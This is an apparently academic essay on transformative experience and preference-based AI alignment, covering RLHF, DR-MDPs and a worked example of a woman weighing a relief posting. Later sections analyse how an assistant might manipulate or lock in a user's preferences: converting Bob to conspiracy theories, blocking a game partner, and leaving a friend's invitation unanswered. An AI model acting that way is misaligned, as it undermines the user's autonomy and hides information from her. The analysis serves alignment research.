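# Transformative experience as a problem for preference-based AI alignment

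## What a transformative experience is and why it troubles an AI that serves preferences

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and also changes her core preferences. The standard example is having a first child. Philosophers also discuss war, emigration, religious conversion and serious illness. Preference-based alignment means building an AI system to act on a model of what a person prefers, usually learned from her choices or ratings. Transformative experiences are a problem for this approach because the AI will reach different conclusions depending on whether it acts on her preferences from before the experience or after it. The AI's own conduct may also help determine whether she has the experience at all.

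### How preferences become a training target

A person prefers A to B when she ranks A above B. Economists and decision theorists usually represent her whole ranking with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few consistency axioms behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The machine-learning counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or to each step on the way to one. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to maximise the total. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the word "preferentist" for the cluster of views behind this practice, including the view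 that a system is aligned with a person when it maximises the satisfaction of her preferences. They think this approach dominates the field and is mistaken.

Nobody can write down a person's reward function from scratch, so engineers estimate one from evidence, which is called reward learning. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about its answers and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it remains the part that deals with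 preferences.

The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The model supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of someone preferring response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, which turns any gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

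That formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A reward model fitted to one person's comparisons therefore carries information about how far apart her options are for her, but not about whether her 8 stands for the same amount as someone else's 8, or as her own 8 some years later.

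The formula also assumes that there is one set of scores to find. Reinforcement learning was developed for problems where a given action in a given state always returns the same number, whereas human preferences, in Lambert's words, "constantly drift throughout their experiences". *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) observes that most approaches to alignment still treat preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimise. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a further, underlying assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, so a machine aligned with the preferences is also aligned with the values. A transformative experience challenges both assumptions because it changes a person's values, and their preferences change as a result.

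None of this is a problem for much of current practice. Raters in RLHF mostly judge things like how well a response follows instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be adequate for buying groceries or planning a trip. The problem arises for an assistant meant to help one person over many years and in most areas of her life.

### Paul's two conditions

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, states the definition strictly. An experience has to be epistemically transformative and personally transformative.

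An experience is epistemically transformative if it is of a kind new to the person and she can find out what it is like only by having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of someone who grew up without Vegemite and tastes it for the first time. She learns a flavour she could not have known from descriptions or other people's reports, but nothing else about her has to change.

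An experience is personally transformative if it changes one of a person's core preferences, and with it something important about what she cares about or what kind of person she takes herself to be. In Paul's account, the epistemic change causes the personal one. Once someone knows what the experience is like, she can imagine and weigh situations she couldn't before, and what she discovers by doing so changes her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account is a little looser and allows the two changes to occur together without one causing the other.

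Paul's most famous case is imaginary. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of her book on the subject, the reader has a single chance to become a vampire. All the reader's friends, whose interests and lives were much like hers, have already accepted, and they love it. They say that life has a meaning it never had before, that they would not go back if they could, and that a mere human cannot understand why. The chapter warns that the friends are no longer human, so their testimony reflects the preferences of vampires. Approval of an experience by the person it has changed can be called later endorsement. The vampires' endorsement is unanimous and may be entirely sincere, but becoming vampires produced it, so its value to anyone still deciding is uncertain.

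Paul's real-life example is parenthood. She holds that a person cannot know beforehand what it will be like to be bound to her own child, and that having the child can permanently change what she cares about. Some parents find that the trade-off between joy and difficulty does not suit them. Others are surprised by what parenthood is like, but becoming parents changes them so that they welcome it. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that nobody can rationally make this choice by projecting what having a child would be like, a claim that needs separate treatment.

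Critics have questioned how often the epistemic condition holds. Elizabeth Harman objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience, so having a first child would not be transformative for her. On this view, whether an experience is transformative depends on the person. That seems right, but it also means that an AI cannot use a list of experiences to determine in advance which ones will be transformative for a particular user. Others hold that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining a familiar one.

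Most of these objections don't remove the AI's problem, because it comes mainly from the personal condition. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes an argument by R. A. Briggs that the puzzle for decision theory arises whenever preferences shift, whether or not the shift involves a new kind of experience. Likewise, an AI that knows a user's values will change has to choose between two sets of values even if the user can picture the new life quite well. The epistemic condition also prevents the AI from avoiding the choice by asking her. Before the experience, she can report what she now thinks of the life that would follow, but not what she would think of it while living it.

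### Changed values and better information

Preferences change constantly without any transformation. A commuter who prefers the bus switches to the train when she learns that it is quicker. She wanted to get home early all along, and has just learned a better way to do it. Kanwal and Tran put preferences of this sort in a layer of instrumental goals, separate from a person's identity and from her values.

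For changes like the commuter's, an AI can reasonably aim at what the person would prefer if she were better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept as a partial solution. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) extends a similar idea to people who are still working out their moral preferences as they decide: if their later choices reflect better-formed preferences, alignment should follow those choices. Genuine value change, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it, offers no such target. They argue that when values change through drift, deliberate choice or transformation, the new preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the old ones.

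In Paul's cases, a transformative experience changes a person's knowledge and her values together. She learns what the experience is like, but knowing what a life is like does not settle how much to care about the things in it, so her later preferences are not simply better-informed versions of her earlier ones. The vampires, for example, know how blood tastes and also now want it. A rough test helps separate the two kinds of change. Suppose someone could give the person every fact she is going to learn while leaving her present values alone. If her ranking of the options would change, the change was at least partly due to information. Whatever remains is a change in values. In a truly transformative case nobody can run this test, because she can get the crucial information only through the experience that also changes her values.

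### A formal model of a person who changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models cases in which the person changes along with the world. Its model extends the Markov Decision Process (MDP), the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem. An MDP has a set of states of the world $S$, a set of actions $A$ the AI can take, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps.

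A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, is the tuple

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle .$$

The model adds $\Theta$, the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything about her that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so she can give the same event a high reward in one cognitive state and a low reward in another. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which means that the AI's action at each step influences both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. The AI can therefore change which reward function is hers by moving her from one $\theta$ to another, although the functions $R_\theta$ themselves stay the same.

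Because $\theta$ is so inclusive, a person can move from one cognitive state to another without being transformed, or even changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change in someone's reward function. They leave $\theta$ broad because existing reward-learning methods do not separate beliefs, moods and appetites from preferences, so all of these affect the reward function a method learns. In the worked example below, the differences between cognitive states are differences in values.

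An MDP has an optimal policy, and finding it is a technical matter, but a DR-MDP may not have one. A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$, where $R_\theta$ is used to rate every step, even those at which the person is in a different cognitive state. A state $\theta$ is reachable if at least one policy gives the person some chance of ending up in it. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$.

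Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob and an AI that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates each step at 10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and his ratings change to −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing them. The best policy under his natural preferences is never to show him conspiracy theories, while the best policy under his changed preferences is always to show them, even when he does not yet want them. The case is normatively ambiguous because no policy satisfies both sets of preferences.

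Most people will side with the natural Bob. The same paper has a companion case with the same structure and numbers, in which Diana lies tired on her couch scrolling through her phone and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want the nudge. Once energised, she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Here many people lean towards the Diana whom the AI has influenced. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, the difference in judgement must come from something outside the model. No general rule that takes only the states, actions, transitions and rewards as input could favour both the natural Bob and the energised Diana.

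Carroll and colleagues argue that the ambiguity remains even if the designer treats $\theta$ as one more feature of the state and writes a single reward function that takes it into account. When the person changes from one $\theta$ to another during a step, the designer still has to decide which $\theta$ the reward function should use to evaluate that step. Using the current $\theta$ at every step is itself a substantive choice, and in Bob's case it favors converting him if there are three or more steps.

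### The posting example

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case. A relief organisation has offered Lena a gruelling posting. She trusts her AI assistant with large decisions, and it could make either path happen, by encouraging her and clearing the practical obstacles or by helping her decline and get on with the life she has. The posting would change her values and teach her things about the work and herself that no briefing could convey, so it meets both of Paul's conditions.

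The table rates each path from 0 to 10 per year of the life that follows. The ratings leave out the hardship of the posting itself, which comes before those years.

| Who is judging | Life after staying | Life after going |
|---|---|---|
| Lena now ($\theta_{\text{now}}$) | 6 | 2 |
| Lena after going ($\theta_{\text{go}}$) | 3 | 8 |
| Lena after staying ($\theta_{\text{stay}}$) | 7 | 2 |

Lena now prefers staying, 6 to 2. If she goes, she will come to prefer having gone, 8 to 3, and will be glad to have got past her earlier reluctance. If she stays, she will prefer having stayed, 7 to 2. The small rise from 6 to 7 resembles an effect in ordinary psychology. Kanwal and Tran cite many experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less.

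So each later Lena approves of the path she took. An assistant that aimed for whichever outcome she would later endorse could not use that aim to choose between staying and going, because she would endorse either. The strength of her approval does not help, since both later Lenas prefer their own path by 5 points. In DR-MDP terms, the case is normatively ambiguous because all three cognitive states are reachable, and a policy of helping her stay is optimal with respect to $\theta_{\text{now}}$ and $\theta_{\text{stay}}$, while a policy of helping her go is optimal with respect to $\theta_{\text{go}}$.

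The numbers are made up, and for now we treat them as comparable across rows, so the 8 in the middle row is more than the 7 in the bottom one. Reward learning does not justify this. If we subtract 3 from both ratings Lena gives after going, they become 0 and 5. She would make all the same choices, and a model fitted to her comparisons could not detect the difference, yet her 5 would now be lower than the 7 of the Lena who stayed. Carroll and colleagues also treat comparability between a person's different selves as an assumption. Several, but not all, of the possible answers depend on this assumption.

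The assistant could answer in four broad ways. It could follow Lena's prior preferences, the ones she holds before the experience, and help her stay. It could follow her later preferences, the ones it predicts she will hold afterwards, but then it must explain how it chooses between two futures when Lena would be satisfied in each. It could combine the preferences of her different selves into one standard, which requires weights for those selves and usually some way of comparing their numbers. Or it could avoid choosing among the preferences and consider something else, such as whether the change in her came about in an acceptable way.

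Hardship makes all four answers harder to defend. The bite in Paul's vampire story is swift and painless. Parenthood brings heavy burdens, but many people who choose it already wanted a child, so their earlier and later preferences agree. Lena does not want to go. If she goes, the hardship is certain and comes first, and it falls on the woman who objected to it. Her approval comes only afterwards, if at all. That approval is stipulated in the table, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists tragedy among the varieties of transformative experience, notes that the trauma of war can leave people with scars that change their outlook for life, and that failure and loss sometimes change people for the better.

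Even if Lena later approves of the posting, what her approval means is open to dispute. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics discusses people whose preferences change after they suddenly become poor. Their new preferences may be rational in their new circumstances, but it would still have been better for them not to become poor. Lena's 8 could likewise be a sensible adjustment to what the posting did to her, or it could reflect a life she was right to come to value. Her assistant has to act before she gives that 8, and if it helps her turn down the posting, she never will.

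## Whether a person can rationally choose an experience that will change her values

If Lena could settle the matter by thinking it through, her assistant could give her the facts, wait for her decision and help her carry it out. Paul's best-known argument is that someone facing a transformative experience cannot settle it in the way most people try to. If Paul is right, an assistant that defers to Lena's reluctance to go is relying on a guess, which is no better founded than enthusiasm would be.

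### Paul's argument

Paul imagines someone who is free to have a first child and decides whether to by picturing life as a parent and comparing it with life without children. Paul argues against deciding this way.

1. To choose rationally, a person needs values for the possible outcomes of each option. Rough values will do, but she must have grounds for them.
2. When she decides by asking what each life would be like for her, those values depend largely on what the lives are like.
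3. She cannot know what a transformative experience is like until she has had it.
4. So she has no grounds for giving that outcome a value, and no rational way of comparing it with the alternative.

The conclusion applies both to choosing to have a child and to choosing not to. Someone who stays childless because she imagines she would hate parenthood has reasoned no better than someone who has a child because she imagines she would love it.

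Step 3 draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has learned everything science can teach about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that, before she leaves the room, Mary can also only guess, without any grounds, whether red will delight or frighten her, and how strongly.

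Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown, but Paul argues that these fail too. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the maximax rule picks the option whose best outcome is best. Both require the chooser to know how good or bad the outcomes would be. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can apply maximin and order the steak, because she has eaten decent steak and bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "it tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome, but she doesn't know how bad that taste would be.

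Sebo and Paul make a stronger claim in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*. They hold that before the experience, a person's value function for the outcome is undefined, so there is no number for her to be unsure about. Having the experience does not fully solve this problem. A new parent can value the life she now has, but she still cannot accurately value the life she would have had by now without the child.

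If the argument is right, Lena isn't entitled to the 2 in the top row of the posting example, her present rating of life after going, to the extent that it comes from imagining that life. Her 6 for staying is safer, since that life would resemble the one she has. But she then has no rating of going to compare it with, so the 6 doesn't favour staying.

### Whether an unfamiliar experience can have a known value

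Many critics attack the move from step 3 to step 4. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement doesn't know what it is like, but she knows that it is bad. Their main example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which is free to enter and gives customers an experience that is new to almost all of them. Thousands have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued the experience. A newcomer can rationally expect to value it too, and rationally go in, with no idea what it is.

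Besides other people's reports, Dougherty and colleagues cite behaviour as evidence, since anyone watching a dog race around a beach can see that he is enjoying himself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Resemblance to familiar experiences is also evidence. If Mary dislikes every salty, savoury food she has tried and learns that Vegemite is salty and savoury, she has reason to expect to dislike it. Sharadin (2015) argues that such reasonable expectations are enough to make the ordinary way of deciding rational. New parents, for instance, usually lose sleep and money, and many childless people know what that is like.

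Dougherty and colleagues also think Paul's argument proves too much. Almost any decision might lead to some new kind of experience. If Mary accepts a first date, there is a small chance that she will eventually become a parent. If she cannot assign a value to that outcome, she cannot calculate the expected value of the date either. According to them, Paul has since narrowed the argument to high-stakes choices.

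Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, argues that much of this is ordinary uncertainty. One of her examples is Mike May, who regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness. He could not have known beforehand what seeing would be like. But Chang supposes that he might have given it a 50% chance of being thrilling, a 35% chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10% chance of being scary. He had felt all of those things before, so he could attach a rough value to each. Suppose he chose 8, −4 and −6, with 0 for staying blind, and cautiously counted the remaining 5% as scary too. The expected value of the operation would be

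$$0.50(8) + 0.35(-4) + 0.15(-6) = 1.7,$$

so he should have it. Paul's point about intensity still matters, though. If the confusion and depression deserved −12 instead of −4, the total would be −1.1 and he should refuse.

Rough values can settle a choice between options that differ greatly in value, but often not between options that are close. Chang observes that anyone can know that having a child is better than being skinned alive. That seems enough to show that the value of parenthood is not simply undefined, but people deciding whether to have a child are comparing it with remaining childless, which may be much closer in value.

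The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case from the philosopher McKinnon in which the options differ greatly in value. Many trans people suffer severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. Someone in that position may not know what life after transitioning will be like, but she knows that the alternative is terrible. Her decision to transition can be rational, assuming only that the unknown life is unlikely to be as bad. This reasoning does not apply to Lena, because her life if she stays will be a comfortable 6.

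Paul answers that people who choose in this way are not basing their choice on what the experience will be like. She sets aside cases, such as being eaten by a shark, where nobody needs to imagine the outcome to judge its value. Chang replies that Paul has conceded a lot, because if we can know the value of some wholly unfamiliar experiences in advance, unfamiliarity alone cannot be what makes the others hard to value.

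Chang also rejects step 2 for most important choices. May's operation offered him more independence and a closer life with his family, and he could value those without knowing how seeing would feel. Lena can likewise find out how many people the posting would help and how dangerous it is. Paul accepts that such considerations count but holds that a sufficiently good or bad experience could outweigh them. That is possible, but the difficulty then depends on how much the experience matters in each case.

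### Authenticity and the change in values

Paul also objects that relying on reports isn't an authentic way to choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the view, a person choosing her own future has to value the outcome herself and cannot adopt the values other people have given it. Dougherty and colleagues discuss Paul's example of Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but decides to have one simply because the evidence shows that it would maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, since Anne has to ignore her own preferences about what her life will be like.

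Dougherty and colleagues don't find it bizarre. Anne's utility depends on her preferences, so she has simply learned that parenthood would satisfy them better than she thought. They suspect Paul has confused two senses in which deliberation can be first-personal. It can use the person's own imagination, or it can aim at satisfying her own desires. They think authenticity plausibly requires her to aim at satisfying her own desires, and that she can do this using other people's evidence. Chang similarly argues that even if Mary's exact double told her that seeing red was fine, Mary would still have to decide whether to take the risk.

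People seem to share some of Paul's concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which participants chose between two possible partners, one a better match on paper and the other favoured by gut feeling. Participants strongly preferred the partner favoured by gut feeling and, more generally, favoured intuition when they thought authenticity was at stake. These results show how people like to make such decisions, which may differ from how they should make them.

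I think that Dougherty and colleagues win the argument about evidence, but their reply to the Anne example leaves out something important about Lena.

Nothing suggests that the Mystery Closet changes its customers' values, so Mary can learn from their reports how well the experience would suit someone with values like hers. Returning relief workers are more like Paul's vampires, because their experience produced their approval of it. Even perfect evidence for the middle row of Lena's table might not give her any reason to change the top row.

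The harder problem is the change in values itself, which the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit made central to her 2006 work on big decisions. Chang retells her example of a man who did not want to become the "boring type" who has children. He had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy and approved of what he had become. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that he had no single set of values by which to judge the choice. Chang replies that standard theory already has an answer, which is to choose by your present preferences once you have updated them to take account of how you expect to change. Lena could follow that procedure, but it favours her earlier self, and her later self could reasonably ask why the earlier preferences should decide.

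### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for Lena to ask whether she wants to discover what life after the posting is like and who she would become, instead of whether she would enjoy that life. She can know now how much she wants to find out, so she can choose rationally. Paul holds that she can also choose authentically, because the wish is her own.

The proposal suits Lena's situation in one respect, since she is choosing between a familiar life and an unfamiliar one. It works less well when both options are transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that valuing discovery for its own sake gives a person no way to rank one discovery above another. The encyclopedia adds that curiosity seems a poor reason for having a child, who also has a stake in the decision. Chang thinks the proposal replaces the problem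 with a different one, because people deciding whether to have a child are not mainly deciding whether to acquire knowledge.

The problem is worse if the posting might bring hardship. Lena would satisfy her curiosity just as fully if the posting ruined her life, so she still has to decide how much suffering the discovery is worth. If she isn't curious, the proposal gives her no reason to go.

An assistant that accepted Paul's view would mostly supply information. It could tell Lena how long the posting lasts, what the dangers are and how often people come home early. It should also tell her that nobody can show her what the posting will be like, and then ask whether she wants to find out. It should not present a vivid description of her future life as a preview.

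### Growing into new values

Callard's account starts with people who are trying to acquire a value they do not yet fully have. Someone who wants to appreciate wine cannot at first taste what experts taste. She has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason to pursue a good of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". This reason makes her early efforts rational, and her grasp improves as she practises. Callard thinks people often become parents in a similar way. By the time a couple decide to try for a child, they may have spent years thinking and learning about parenthood, so the decision is part of a longer change.

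This explains how a person can work towards new values without already holding them. It applies less easily to sudden changes, and it requires her to aspire to something. Lena might admire a friend who does relief work and dimly sense that the friend understands something she doesn't, which would give her a proleptic reason to learn more. If she sees nothing of value in that life, her later 8 does not give her such a reason now.

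A recruit to a cult may dimly sense a truth that she will appreciate once she has joined, and she may practise hard to reach it. Her reason has the same form as the wine lover's, so something else must distinguish good aspirations from bad ones.

On Callard's account, a helper should support practice. If Lena already admires relief work, the assistant could help her learn a language, volunteer locally or meet people who have done the job. Trying to create that admiration would be quite different.

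### Committing to one of two lives

Chang distinguishes transformation by an event that follows a choice from transformation by the choice itself. One of her examples of the second kind is close to Lena's case. A Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up a luxurious life to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone, and making that choice may change who she is before she treats anyone there.

The account depends on the idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang tests for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose that someone finds neither parenthood nor childlessness better overall. If the two were equally good, adding a part-time nanny would make parenthood better. Often it wouldn't, and in those cases the two are not equally good.

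When two options are on a par, the reasons that the world supplies, which Chang calls given reasons, do not settle which one to choose. The person can then commit herself to some feature of one option, such as the bond between parent and child. Her commitment creates a new reason, which may make that option the one she has most reason to choose. She becomes someone for whom the two options are no longer on a par. Given reasons still take priority, so her commitment cannot justify an option that they already rule out.

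Whether Lena can do this depends on what her given reasons are. If they are just her present preferences, her ratings favor staying by 6 to 2, and that settles the choice without a commitment. If they include the worth of the work and the other goods in each life, the options might be on a par, though her ratings alone would not show it. Even then, she could not use the account to decide which life to commit to, because committing to either would create a reason for it. Philosophers also dispute whether willing something can create a reason.

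A helper should not interfere at this point, since only Lena can make the commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Akhlaghi, who defends a "moral duty not to interfere with the autonomous self-making of others". But Lena's assistant can't easily avoid influencing her. Chang warns that people who don't commit may drift, for example by taking the path of least resistance. Lena may drift into going if the assistant clears the obstacles to the posting, or into staying if it leaves them in place. The assistant may do best to make both options feasible and then wait.

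### Taking small steps

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could make a big decision rationally, in the sense of picking the best option, but she thought people could still act reasonably. These decisions are so difficult because they break sharply with a person's earlier life and cannot be undone. People can try to make the break smaller and easier to reverse. A couple considering marriage, for example, can live together first.

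This demands less of Lena than the other accounts do. She could go on a two-week visit without being curious about her future self, aspiring to anything or finding her options on a par. The assistant's job would be to make the choice easy to reverse if she is miserable, by arranging the visit, asking her employer to hold her job and making sure she can afford to come home.

Being able to back out protects her less against a change in her values. Sebo and Paul discuss someone who is considering a career in finance so she can give the money away, but worries that the job would weaken her commitment to giving. She could take classes or a summer internship first. But an internship that shows her what the career is like may already be changing her preferences.

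Lena's ratings show how this could happen. She now prefers staying by 4 points, and after the full posting she would prefer having gone by 5. Suppose ten short visits would produce the same total change in equal steps, each moving her 0.9 points towards going. After four visits she still prefers staying by 0.4 points, and after five she prefers going by 0.5. She can stop at any time, but from the fifth visit onwards she no longer wants to. When she agreed to the first visit she would have refused the full posting, and nobody ever asked her to accept it.

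Lena can agree to each visit without agreeing to where the visits lead. If the assistant expects the visits to change her, it should tell her before the first one, while she still has the values that might make her refuse. Small steps can still be a good idea. Friendships and marriages often develop this way, and few people think they were tricked into them.

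## Following the preferences held beforehand

Lena's assistant could settle the conflict by siding with the woman it is dealing with now. It would learn what she values before the posting and use those values to judge everything that follows, including years in which she may no longer hold them. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. If $\theta_0$ is her cognitive state at the start, the assistant picks the policy with the highest expected value of

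$$U_{\text{initial}} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_0}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(x_{H-1}),$$

where $x_t$ stands for what happens at step $t$: the state of the world, the assistant's action and the state that follows. The subscript on $R$ stays at $\theta_0$ at every step, whatever happens to her in the meantime.

In the posting example, $\theta_0$ is $\theta_{\text{now}}$, so only the top row of the table counts. Staying is worth 6 a year and going is worth 2, which comes to 60 against 20 over ten years, so the assistant helps her stay. Counting the hardship of the posting, which the ratings leave out, would widen the gap. The rule doesn't use the other two rows, so her different selves' ratings don't have to be comparable, and doubling every rating in the middle row wouldn't change the result.

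Engineers can end up with this objective without choosing it. Carroll and colleagues point out that if engineers fit a reward model to one user's initial judgements, training a system on it for long-run reward amounts to maximising $U_{\text{initial}}$.

### Why the present Lena might have the final say

Only the present Lena can answer questions, refuse, give her reasons and correct the assistant's picture of her. The other two rows of the table are forecasts. If the assistant steered her into the posting despite her objections, it would impose a hardship on her for the sake of approval she has not yet given.

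In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) accepts that it may be wrong to override someone's present desires, even for her own good, because doing so infringes her autonomy. But when the question is what would be best for her, he holds that all the parts of her life count equally and that her present desires get no extra weight. So respect for Lena gives the assistant a strong reason not to push her into going, but it doesn't show that staying would give her the better life.

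Lena could also use an argument from Parfit. Few people believe they should try to fulfil desires they have lost for good. If a desire can lose its force because it is past, he asks, why should a desire someone doesn't have yet have full force today? Where a preference rests on an ideal or a moral belief, he thinks a person has reason to act on the ideal she holds now, even though she will have contrary reasons if she later changes her mind. This supports staying, but only while Lena holds her present values. If she goes anyway and comes to care about relief work, the same argument will favour her new values, while the initial-reward objective will still favour her old ones.

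### Binding a later self

Some people want their present values to outlast them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only his "later self". Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

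Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it. Parfit considers two exceptions: a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, and Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. Their helpers can ignore the later pleas because addiction or temptation impairs the man's judgement. The Russian's judgement is not impaired, so if his wife is still bound, it must be because the man now asking is not, in the relevant sense, the man she promised. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way. On the view of identity he favours, what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be strong or weak.

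This is a good argument for an assistant that keeps certain promises, but Lena hasn't asked for a promise. The Russian foresaw the change, named the ideal he wanted to protect and asked his wife to hold him to it. Lena just prefers to stay. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant holds her to every preference she has at the start, as if she had asked it to.

Dividing a life into successive selves also counts against the rule. Parfit says that the wife might feel she has obligations to two different people, and the second is her husband as he is now. The more the posting changes Lena, the easier it is to say that she cannot release the assistant from its duty to her earlier self, but it also becomes harder to justify running her life by someone else's wishes. Readers may also sympathize with the young Russian partly because he wants to give his land to the peasants. If he had started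 out as a reactionary and made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, fewer readers would want her to enforce the promise after he had become a generous old man.

Doctors and families face a version of the problem when a patient with dementia has left an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such patients' current preferences often differ from their earlier ones, and that the law does not regard them as competent to change the directive, so somebody else has to choose which preferences to respect.

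The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following the earlier preferences in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, enjoying her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painting the same picture again and again. Dworkin imagined that, while still competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she then fell ill. He distinguished her experiential interest in enjoying things from her critical interest in having her life go well by her own considered convictions. Margo can no longer form such convictions, so in Dworkin's view her earlier ones keep their authority and her doctors should let her die.

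Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, rejected this conclusion. She argued that people who write directives know little about what dementia will be like for them, and cannot revise their decision once they find out. She also doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed. In her view, the doctors should be concerned first with the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life.

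Dworkin's argument gives the initial-reward objective only limited support, because it relies on Margo having lost the capacity for considered convictions. Lena would come back from the posting with convictions as considered as her present ones. Dresser's point about ignorance applies much better to Lena, because her rating of 2 for life after going is, like a dementia directive, a judgement about a condition she has never been in.

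The initial reward function also appeals to engineers because it seems to avoid influence incentives. An objective creates an influence incentive when the best policy for achieving it includes changing the person's preferences. If the assistant were rewarded for Lena's satisfaction at each moment, it could gain by making her easier to satisfy. Under $U_{\text{initial}}$, her later opinions don't affect the score, so the assistant seems to have nothing to gain by changing them. Carroll and colleagues agree that this removes the direct incentive, but they show that the assistant may still have reason to interfere with how she develops, in two ways.

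### Lock-in

Lock-in means holding a person to previously recorded preferences after she has changed, or when doing so keeps her from changing. Writers on the long-term future have mostly used the term for the possibility that advanced AI might freeze the values of whole societies. Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person interacting with one AI system.

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the initial-reward objective works well if the AI first interacts with Bob before his conversion. But suppose it first interacts with him afterwards, and he later recovers and no longer wants to see conspiracy theories. The AI would then do best to convert him again, because the objective is based on the preferences he had when they first interacted.

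In a second example, a robot prevents a person from discovering new preferences. The robot helps a human player in a cooperative cooking game. She cares about the team's score and likes delivering finished soups, but players in this model come to enjoy whatever they do. She notices that she could carry an onion to a pot on her way back, which would raise the score with almost no effort. But delivering one onion would make her like delivering onions as much as soups, and she would then prefer a way of playing that is worse by her original preferences. Judged by those original preferences, the robot's best policy is to block her before she picks up the onion.

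Lena's assistant, which handles her messages, could be in the same position if a friend just home from relief work invited her to dinner. Suppose it predicts that the dinner would raise the chance of her taking the posting by 10 percentage points. By her present ratings, she would lose 4 points a year by taking the posting, or 40 over ten years, so the dinner has an expected loss of 4 points. Unless she would value the evening at more than that, the assistant does best to leave the invitation unanswered.

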